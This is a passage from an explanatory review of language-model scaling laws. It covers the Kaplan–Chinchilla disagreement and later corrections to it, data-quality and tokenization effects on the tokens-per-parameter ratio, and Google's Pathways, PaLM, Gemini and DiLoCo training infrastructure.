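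The disagreement affects loss less than it seems to. With Gopher's compute budget, the formula predicts a loss only about 0.003 nats higher for a 70-billion-parameter model than for a 40-billion-parameter one, far less than the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs. Loss changes so little near the best size that a developer can miss that size by a factor of almost two and hardly notice. This also makes the exact minimum hard to find by experiment.

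### Twenty tokens per parameter

The derivation explains why the ratio of tokens to parameters might stay constant, but the value of that constant has to come from measurements. Dividing the paper's recommended tokens by parameters gives the following:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter, training curves | IsoFLOP curves | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
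| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The training curves give almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter throughout, and Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the result, was also trained at that ratio. These figures led to what Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, call the "20-to-1" heuristic, which researchers now use as a standard setting. For example, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) selects the Pythia models it studies using a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

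Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size, N, is the square root of C/120. For GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, that is about 51 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The older formula recommended at least 300 billion parameters. A compute-optimal model of GPT-3's actual size would need 3.5 trillion tokens and about twelve times the compute.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the constants A and B, which can change with the vocabulary, the quality of the text and the design of the network. Even if parameters and tokens should always grow together, the best ratio for another developer's data could be 10 or 40.

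### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first checked their advice at 10^21 FLOP. For this budget, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training curves give 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

For the large test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. The three methods recommended between 40 and 67 billion parameters, but DeepMind chose 70 billion, partly because of how much text it had and partly for efficiency on its chips. Chinchilla has as many layers as Gopher but is half as wide, and it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Gopher.

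These are the scores in percent, with Megatron-Turing NLG where the paper gives it:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 | |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 | |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 | 47.9 |
| Natural Questions, facts from memory, five examples | 24.5 | 31.5 | |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
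| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 79.2 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

The RACE-h result for Megatron-Turing NLG came from a different prompt format, so only the other two scores in that row are comparable.

Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, according to the paper's abstract, more than 7 points above Gopher. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, tied on two and did worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Both models scored below 45 percent on all four, where guessing would score 25 percent, so some of Gopher's leads there may be noise.

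The gains were largest on tests of knowledge and reading and smallest on tests of everyday common sense, where Gopher already did about as well as a model with nearly twice its parameters. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent without any examples in the prompt, compared with Gopher's 29.5 percent. Its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's. Chinchilla also needs less compute per token to run, since it has a quarter as many parameters.

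Gopher and Chinchilla used only approximately equal compute. By the 6ND rule, Gopher took 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla took 5.88 × 10^23, or 17 percent more. Cutting Chinchilla's training text to 1.2 trillion tokens would remove the difference, and the fitted formula predicts that this would raise its loss by less than 0.01 nats. The extra compute can therefore explain only a small part of Chinchilla's advantage.

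Differences in the training method are harder to dismiss. Chinchilla used AdamW, a newer version of Gopher's training algorithm, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. It also had a slightly different vocabulary and mixture of texts. In a trial with 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's algorithm and precision settings gave clearly better results than Gopher's. Nobody ran a 70-billion-parameter model with Gopher's settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new split. The small test at 10^21 FLOP isolates that effect better, but it compares models much closer in size.

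### A small gap in loss and a large one on tests

With the printed constants, the formula predicts nearly the same loss for both models, 1.993 nats for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 nats to the parameter term, and its additional text removes 0.09 from the data term. The less rounded exponents lower both losses by 0.02 to 0.03 nats and narrow the gap to about 0.05.

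Chinchilla's loss is only 3 percent lower than Gopher's, but 1.69 nats of each loss is a floor that no model can go below. Gopher is 0.30 nats above the floor and Chinchilla 0.25, so Chinchilla removed almost a fifth of Gopher's reducible loss. This makes its gains of 7 points on MMLU and 11 on BIG-bench less surprising.

To match Chinchilla without changing size, Gopher would have needed roughly 700 billion training tokens, which would have taken well over twice its actual training compute. Adding parameters instead would have helped less. With the printed constants, even a model of infinite size trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. With the less rounded exponents, a match is possible in principle but takes more than 100 trillion parameters.

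The size of the improvement also varied widely between kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and measured bits per byte, a version of the loss that does not depend on the vocabulary. Chinchilla did better on every part, by 3 percent on ordinary web pages, 11 percent on computer code and 16 percent on old books. Some of this improvement may come from memorization, because a larger training set is more likely to contain the test passages. They therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where they considered this less of a concern.

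Test scores can also amplify small changes in probability. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong one 0.33. If better training changes these to 0.34 and 0.30, the loss on that one token falls by about 0.13 nats, but the score for the question goes from zero to full marks. A model that is nearly right on many questions can therefore gain several points from a slight improvement. A model may gain nothing if its probabilities for the correct options are already far above those for the wrong ones, or far below them. Hoffmann and colleagues had no equation for converting loss into an MMLU score.

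Even the two computed losses are projections, because Chinchilla used about 200 times the compute of the largest isoFLOP budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the original runs that used less compute and predicted the losses of those that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### Two large runs and a bending curve

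Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Chinchilla and Gopher are their only two comparable runs at large scale. They trained Chinchilla once and had nothing of intermediate size. The two runs can show that 70 billion parameters with more text beat 280 billion with less, but not that 70 billion is the best size. A model with 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens might have done equally well, as the small changes in loss around the estimated best size suggest.

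All three methods assume that the best model size follows a straight line on log-log axes, but the measurements bend slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues divided the points along the envelope of the training curves into thirds by compute and fitted a line to each. The slopes differed, and the lines fitted to larger runs implied smaller models at high compute. Their projections leave out this bend, so if it is real and continues, even the new advice makes the largest models too big.

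Almost all the runs also had fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which found that the original fit does not hold for much longer training. The formula is therefore most reliable near the ratio it gives as optimal.

The scaling runs used less than one full pass over the data, so nearly every token was new. Chinchilla's training, however, went through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. The paper's figures for each part of the dataset imply that the whole dataset held about 2.4 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would have needed more than that, and one with a trillion parameters would have needed about 21 trillion. The formula counts all of those tokens as new, and the experiments did not measure how much a model learns from repeated text.

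## Why did the two laws disagree, and does the newer one hold?

With ten thousand times the compute, the best model is about 830 times larger under Kaplan and colleagues' law but only 100 times larger under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Developers can use the newer law with some confidence if the gap came from mistakes in the older experiments, but if it came from differences in training text or network design, neither law necessarily holds for other developers' models.

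Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had measured most losses partway through long runs, before the learning rate had fallen much, which made short training look worse than it was. That could have led them to overestimate how much text is best for small compute budgets, and so to underestimate how much more is needed for larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute between model size and text.

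### Three errors that hit small models hardest

In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding the older experiment and correcting it one step at a time. They used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, two collections of web text and over 900 training runs. These are the results on one collection, with each fitted line extended to Chinchilla's compute:

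| Experiment | Exponent for parameters | Best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer settings tuned instead, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because 0.73 is an adjusted figure. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute smaller batches would have saved.

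The last layer of a transformer turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count this layer's compute, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the embedding table, which they had also left out. The uncounted share is about 10 percent of the compute for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. If the best combinations at two compute budgets were really 10 million parameters with 200 million tokens and 1 billion parameters with 20 billion tokens, parameters would grow a hundredfold for ten thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.5. If 90 percent of the small model and 10 percent of the large one were left out, parameters would seem to grow 900-fold for 90,000 times the compute, an exponent of 0.6.

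Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model 3,000 warmup steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. That can be more than a small model's entire compute-optimal run, so small models had to train for too long just to finish warmup. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

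The third error was using the same optimizer settings for every model size. With half a million tokens in each batch, a small model's best run lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues found that the best batch size grows roughly as N^0.70 and the best learning rate falls roughly as N^−0.36. With small batches, AdamW, the training algorithm, also had to average its noisy measurements over more steps.

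Learning-rate decay had little effect on the optimal split of compute between parameters and data. Adding it lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the experiment that reproduced the newer law used a constant learning rate. Decay is still worth using because it reduces the loss, and does so more at larger compute budgets.

Fixing the warmup and tuning the settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the lowest compute budgets but barely changed it at the highest. Errors like these change the slope of the fitted line, and extending that line more than ten thousandfold in compute produces a fortyfold error in model size. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias the corrected experiment towards that ratio, though they estimate that the effect is small.

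### How much does the parameter count explain?

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, get most of the way with counting alone. In a transformer of fixed proportions, the embedding table grows with the width and the rest of the network with the cube of the width. Fitting DeepMind's model sizes, they found that

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N, here only, leaves out the embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters, while at a billion the table adds only 5 percent. Pearce and Song put this expression into DeepMind's formula for the loss and simulated 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes. The simulated best size grew as C^0.74 with the original constants and C^0.78 with a corrected set. A law with equal growth can therefore look like the older one when the models are small and the count is incomplete.

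They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were excluded. Giving each model several runs with matched decay raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, but under Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation it should have fallen.

The two investigations agree that how parameters are counted matters and that the learning-rate decay schedule hardly does, but they explain the disagreement between the laws differently. Porian and colleagues reproduced the adjusted exponent of 0.73 almost exactly, getting 0.717, when they tuned the settings but left the last layer out of the parameter count and kept the warmup too long. Pearce and Song explain the disagreement without warmup. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times more compute, which favours their account, although the size of the effect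 their table shows for each correction may depend on the order in which they made the corrections.

A small later experiment shows how much the exponent can depend on which parameters are counted. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) studied networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. From a single set of runs, they got an exponent of 0.75 when they left out all vocabulary parameters, 0.62 when they included the last layer and 0.56 when they included everything.

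### Was it a "bug"?

In July 2026, an article that went viral on Chinese social media claimed that a bug in OpenAI's 2020 paper had misdirected the industry and wasted a trillion dollars of compute. According to the commentary *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, the word "bug" came from Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI. In a blog post, he admitted that he had missed the problem too and asked for a corrective note on the paper. The article also claimed that French models learn grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones, which the commentary traced to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

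The 2020 law was wrong about how to split compute between parameters and data, and it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But no single bug caused the error, and the waste was limited. As a rough estimate from DeepMind's formula, with the corrected constants given below, a compute-optimal model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of its compute, Gopher's with half and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third. That is a lot of waste on individual runs, but these models were designed before Chinchilla appeared in March 2022.

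A team could have checked the curve in 2020, so the commentary goes too far when it adds that any team working under that year's conditions would have drawn the same one. Kaplan and colleagues' own plots showed that, at many compute budgets, the best run lasted about as long as the warmup or less. Porian and colleagues' final experiment, including the search for settings, used roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Such a check is easier to design, though, when you know what went wrong.

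### An error in the newer law

Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake too, in the third of their methods, which fits one formula to all the runs. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a chart. They converted the paper's PDF into a format that stores every point as a shape with coordinates and a colour. The position gave each model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. This yielded 245 of the more than 400 runs. They dropped five with very little text for their size and unusually high losses, then fitted the same formula again:

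| Constant | Original, before rounding | Corrected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original search had minimized the average error over the runs instead of the sum. Both have the same best fit, but the average is hundreds of times smaller, which triggered the search's stopping rule too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Rounding then made the printed formula worse, because writing β as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

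The same fault explains a suspiciously precise result. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for parameters between 0.454 and 0.455, a range they estimated by refitting the formula to random resamples of the runs. In each refit, the search barely moved from its starting point, so the estimates were nearly identical whichever runs were sampled. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of the exponent is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

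The correction strengthens the main recommendation, because the third method now gives about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale instead of about 70. It weakens other conclusions. By the unrounded constants in the table, Chinchilla is now 0.16 nats above the floor instead of 0.23, so further scaling has less loss to remove. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla shrinks from about 0.05 nats to 0.03. With the original constants, no realistic model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla. With the new ones, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could, using nearly seven times the compute.

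The new floor is also uncertain. Porian and colleagues fitted a floor of 2.01 nats to their own results, but it dropped to 1.68 when they added two more points from small compute budgets. The formula may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version. On one set of runs, its error when extrapolated to larger models was about a third of the original formula's, but it was hardly better in the farthest extrapolations.

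### Which errors change the advice?

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues reported do not match what a standard formula gives for the same network dimensions. The counts differ for all 50 models, by 7 percent on average and by up to 15 percent. Refitting the law with three different sets of counts made no real difference, and the best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter.

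They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every model's count by the same number changes the best ratio but keeps it constant as compute grows. Adding the same number to every count, or raising the counts of small models while lowering those of large ones, makes the ratio change with compute. Leaving out the embeddings also does this, because it removes most of a small model's parameters and almost none of a large one's. The newer law holds despite its counting errors because they changed every count by roughly the same proportion.

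Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. But their test covers only mistakes in counting, because every refit used the same DeepMind runs, with the same text and vocabulary.

### Better text and longer tokens

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues at Meta (2026) made 23 datasets from one archive of web pages by filtering pages, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They trained over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters, fitted DeepMind's formula to the results for each dataset, and extrapolated five of the fits to the compute used to train Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. The best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

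This is also the most direct challenge to equal growth. The exponent for parameters was 0.48 on one of the five datasets and between 0.30 and 0.34 on the others. At 0.30, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with twice the parameters on five times the text.

There are good reasons to doubt the lowest exponents. Llama 3.1 took thousands of times more compute than any run in the experiment. The five fitted floors also lie between 0.05 and 0.50 nats, and a floor of 0.05 would make text almost perfectly predictable. If a fit puts the floor too low, another term must shrink very slowly to compensate. When that is the data term, β comes out small and the recommended amount of text is very large. Four other fits in the paper used original web text, text rewritten by a language model, or mixtures of the two. Their floors are 1.4 to 1.5 nats, and their constants imply exponents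 of 0.38 to 0.46.

Researchers have not settled whether better text favours larger models or more tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it favours larger models and fewer tokens, with an exponent of 0.578 on one collection. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text.

The number 20 also depends on how long a token is. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models that read text as bytes (in English, roughly one per character) and group the bytes into tokens internally. They varied the average token length from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the number of parameters. With 10^20 FLOP, the best amount of training text was always close to 60 bytes per parameter. This equals 60 tokens per parameter when a token is 1 byte, 13 when it is 4.57 bytes (the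 average for a common English vocabulary), and 5 when it is 12 bytes.

Longer tokens reduce the compute needed to process each byte. Under the fitted law, that saving should be split almost evenly between text and model size, so doubling the token length calls for about 40 percent more text and a 43 percent larger model. Another 320 models with conventional vocabularies followed a similar pattern. A developer who changes the vocabulary should therefore keep the ratio of bytes to parameters fixed and let the ratio of tokens to parameters change.

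### Equal growth and the number 20

The exponents from these experiments agree much better than the ratios:

| Experiment | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepMind's runs refitted | 0.51 | about 20 |
| Porian and colleagues, tuned | 0.50 and 0.52 | 11 to 22 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | 0.525 | about 13 with common tokens |
| Saunders and colleagues, all parameters counted | 0.56 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
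| Ardalani and colleagues, five datasets | 0.30 to 0.48 | up to 182 times apart |

Chinchilla's advice to grow parameters and text at roughly the same rate has held up, though the effect of filtering the text is the main open question. But its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is specific to DeepMind's text, vocabulary and networks. The rows also differ in how parameters are counted, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) traces such disagreements to choices that vary at every stage, from the equation to the optimizer.

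Getting the ratio of tokens to parameters wrong does less damage than getting the exponent wrong. By the corrected formula, training a model with Chinchilla's budget at 10 or 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20 wastes only about 3 to 6 percent of the compute. The waste from a wrong exponent grows with the budget, which is why the 2020 law's error mattered little for small models but a great deal for Megatron-Turing NLG.

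## What was Pathways, and what did the models trained with it show?

Google's PaLM (Pathways Language Model), from 2022, has 540 billion parameters, slightly more than Megatron-Turing NLG. Both models were trained on far less text than the Chinchilla law recommends. PaLM's name has caused some confusion because Google has used "Pathways" for both a proposed kind of AI model and a piece of software. The proposed model would run only a small part of itself on any one task. The software runs one computation across thousands of chips, and Google used it to train PaLM. PaLM is an ordinary dense transformer, so it is not the proposed model.

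### One model for many tasks

Jeff Dean, who led Google Research, proposed Pathways in October 2021 in a Google blog post, *Introducing Pathways*. He wrote that most AI models learned a single task from scratch, handled one kind of data, and used the whole network however easy the problem was. He wanted to train one model on thousands or millions of tasks, so that what it learned from estimating the height of land in aerial photographs could help it predict how floodwater would cross that land. The same model would handle text, sound and images. It would also learn which of its parts suited each task and run only those.

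Dean cited two earlier Google models, GShard and Switch Transformer, as evidence for running only some parts of a model. He said they used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models of similar size and were just as accurate. The post reported no results from a model that combined all of these properties. SiliconANGLE's *Google developing ‘next-generation’ AI capable of learning millions of tasks* (2021), a news report published the following day, describes Pathways as an internal project involving several teams.

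### Why lockstep programs stopped at one pod

Google trains its models on TPUs, its own machine learning chips, which it groups into pods. Dedicated links connect the chips within a pod, but pods are connected to each other only by the slower datacenter network. Ordinary computers called hosts each control a few TPUs and send them work.

*PATHWAYS* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers usually ran large models on such machines. Every host ran an identical copy of the program, and all the chips did the same calculation in lockstep on different pieces of the data or the model. At set points the chips pooled their results, for example by adding up the parameter changes each had calculated and giving every chip the total. This approach was fast because each host only had to pass instructions to the chips attached to it.

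But JAX, the Google programming library that many of these models used, could pool results only over the links inside a pod, so a JAX program could not grow beyond one pod. Lockstep is also awkward when different chips should do different work. In a pipeline, one group of chips holds the first layers of the model and passes its results to another group that holds the next layers. In a sparse model, each token needs only the chips that hold certain parameters. Programmers had found ways to force both designs into lockstep, but Barham and colleagues considered lockstep too restrictive.

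### One program in control

Pathways replaces the identical copies with a single program that directs all the chips. TensorFlow, an older Google system, also worked this way, but it was slow on large machines because its instructions had to cross the datacenter network. That typically takes about ten times as long as passing them from a host to its own chips. TensorFlow's plan of the work also grew very large. If a calculation spread over 2,000 chips feeds another spread over 2,000, a naive plan contains four million connections. The Pathways plan has one entry for each calculation, however many chips share it.

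Pathways hides the delay in sending instructions by preparing work before its inputs exist. Most calculations in a neural network produce results whose size is known in advance, so a host can reserve memory and set up its part while earlier parts are still running. For example, a calculation might have 16 stages on 16 hosts, with each stage taking 2 milliseconds to prepare and 1 millisecond to run. If each host waits for the previous one to finish preparing, the last stage cannot start for 32 milliseconds, but if they all prepare at once, the whole calculation finishes in 18. When the size of a result depends on the data, Pathways has to prepare the stages one after another.

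A TPU runs one program at a time and cannot interrupt it. If one chip starts program A while another starts program B, and each program needs both chips to exchange results, both chips wait forever. Pathways therefore gives each cluster a scheduler that puts programs in the same order on all its chips.

Barham and colleagues first measured the cost of central control with a trivial calculation that they repeated many times. On 2,048 TPUs, Pathways kept the chips as busy as JAX did, or about 100 percent utilization, provided each calculation lasted at least 35 milliseconds. On 128 TPUs, 2.3 milliseconds was enough. With real language models of up to 11 billion parameters, on up to 512 TPU cores, the two systems processed the same number of tokens per second. They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters in several arrangements:

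| Arrangement | TPU cores | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 128 | 125,700 |
| Pipeline of 4 stages | 128 | 133,700 |
| Pipeline of 16 stages, one cluster | 128 | 131,400 |
| Pipeline of 16 stages, four clusters | 128 | 131,400 |
| Pipeline of 16 stages | 512 | 507,800 |

Splitting the pipeline over four clusters did not measurably slow training, because the chips could compute while data crossed the datacenter network. The hardest test was training a 136-billion-parameter model on two clusters of 1,024 cores each, which had to exchange about a terabyte of data to combine their results. Training ran at about 97 percent of the speed of a single cluster with as many chips as the two combined.

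Pathways matters for scaling laws because it raises the compute, C, that a developer can put into one model. It does not make a model learn more from a given amount of compute. The same model code reached the same perplexity in the same number of steps on JAX and on Pathways. Barham and colleagues left to future work the feature that Dean's proposal most needed, which was convenient and efficient support for updating different parameters on different examples.

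### PaLM was not sparse

Shao, Basit and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures*, mistakenly write that PaLM reached 540 billion parameters because of the sparsity of Pathways. Their own list of PaLM's changes to the standard transformer includes a different activation function, a more efficient form of attention and the removal of bias terms, but no experts or routing of tokens.

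The mistake would badly distort any estimate of PaLM's compute. GLaM, a Google model that really is sparse, has about 1.2 trillion parameters and uses 97 billion of them on each token, according to the same survey. If PaLM used the same share of its parameters, only 44 billion would be active. The 6ND rule would then give it about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3. As a dense model trained on 780 billion tokens, PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24, or eight times as much as GPT-3. (Shao and colleagues give the token count under PaLM-E, a later model for controlling robots that joins PaLM to a vision model with 22 billion parameters.)

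In reported results, PaLM came close to human performance on four tasks when given only a few examples of each, and it did well on 150 BIG-bench tasks compared with models such as GPT-3. But PaLM was trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and more than twice as much text, and it had a different network architecture. Any of these differences could have improved its scores, so they are poor evidence for the value of parameters alone.

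Developers reused PaLM widely. Google built PaLM-E from it, and made Minerva by training it further on scientific papers and mathematics. This reuse partly achieved Dean's idea of not starting every task from scratch, but each specialised version was still a separate model.

### PaLM on the Chinchilla curve

PaLM trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of DeepMind's formula gives an idea of what this cost:

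| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.950 |
| Best split of PaLM's compute | 154 billion | 2.7 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.938 |
| Cheapest way to PaLM's loss | 116 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.950 |
| PaLM's size with enough text | 540 billion | 9.0 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.895 |

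By the formula, PaLM's limited size adds 0.040 nats to its loss and its limited text adds 0.093. Splitting the same compute optimally between parameters and text would make these nearly equal, at about 0.06 each. This would lower the total by only 0.012 nats, less than the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs. Yet an optimal model would have needed only about 58 percent of PaLM's compute to reach the same loss, and the compute saved would have been enough to train GPT-3 three times. That model would also have had less than a quarter of PaLM's parameters, so it would have taken less compute to run.

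These figures are only illustrative. The formula's constants come from DeepMind's text and vocabulary, which differed from PaLM's. PaLM's training also took over 800 times the compute of the largest isoFLOP budget used to fit the formula.

A simpler version of the formula shows how much the data could matter. Schaeffer and colleagues work out that if both exponents are about 0.35, a best ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. With those values, an optimal model needs 56 percent of PaLM's compute. The figure would be 72 percent if the best ratio for PaLM's text were 10, and 40 percent if the ratio were 40. It is much safer to conclude that PaLM had too little text for its size, since even the lowest best ratio in Porian and colleagues' tuned experiments was 11.

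The 2020 formula would have recommended well over a trillion parameters for PaLM's compute. According to Shao and colleagues, Google instead aimed to improve on PaLM with fewer parameters in PaLM 2 (2023), and the new model was better at mathematics, programming, reasoning and languages other than English. It came in four sizes, the smallest meant for mobile devices. A version with further medical training, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a test of medical questions. The Chinchilla law predicts that a smaller model can do better if it is trained on more text, but better data and methods can produce the same result.

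*Gemini* (2023) explains more explicitly how Google chose the amount of training text for the models that followed. Google used Hoffmann and colleagues' approach for the largest Gemini models, and trained the smaller ones on far more text for their size so that they would perform better for the compute needed to run them.

### Training across datacenters

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPU pods of 4,096 chips in several datacenters. Each pod split the model across its chips and processed different data, and the pods combined their results at every training step. As with Pathways in 2022, one program controlled the whole run.

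At this size, hardware failures waste a significant amount of training time. If a training program saves its parameters to disk only occasionally, it has to reload an old copy after every failure and repeat the lost steps. Google instead kept several copies of the current model in the chips' memory, so a failed part could recover from a healthy copy. The share of time that the largest run spent on useful new steps rose from 85 to 97 percent. Google also expected that, every week or two, a faulty chip would corrupt the run by miscalculating without reporting an error.

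Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, compared with Chinchilla's 67.6. It reached this score by writing out many lines of reasoning for each question and giving the majority answer when enough of them agreed. The score therefore reflects how Google used the model as well as how the company trained it.

Smaller models are also trained across multiple pods when the pods are small. *Gemma* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that Google trained on 16 pods of 256 chips each, using the Pathways method to combine the pods' results over the datacenter network.

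By *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the pods held 8,960 chips and hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Earlier, a failure could stop the run for ten minutes or more while the system found healthy machines. Now the controller dropped the broken group of chips, and after a delay of tens of seconds, training continued at about 97 percent of full speed until the group recovered. When a step looked suspicious, the system repeated it at once and compared the chips' results. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats exposed a real fault. Google says the single controller made both techniques relatively simple to build.

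The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, but about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were repeats or had to be undone. Useful new steps took up about 89 percent of the run, compared with 97 percent for Gemini Ultra.

Gemini 2.5 also comes close to what Dean described in 2021. It handles many tasks, takes in text, images, sound and video, and is a mixture-of-experts model. The main difference is that it chooses experts for each token, whereas Dean wrote about finding the right parts of the network for each task.

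### Training with less communication

All of these runs combine results at every step, so they need very fast connections between sites. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which lets each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the copies are merged. For example, if one parameter starts at 1.00 in two copies and, after 30 steps on different text, is 1.06 in one and 1.02 in the other, the average change is +0.04. An "outer" training step then moves the shared parameter in that direction, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and both copies continue from the new value.

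Would this still work for larger models? Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted scaling laws to find out. They tuned models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, merging the copies every 30 steps, and compared them with ordinary training that combines results at every step. They then used the fitted laws to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. All but the smallest trained on 20 tokens per parameter. These are the final losses:

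| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, one copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | |

The penalty for training several copies of the model shrinks as the model grows, and with two copies it disappears by 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo outperforms ordinary training at larger sizes while cutting communication more than a hundredfold. The communication saving is well established, but the lower loss seems to come from the outer step with its momentum, which a developer could add to a run at one site. DiLoCo with a single copy saves no communication, yet it does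 at least as well as two copies in every row. The advantage at 10 billion parameters is also only 0.004 nats.

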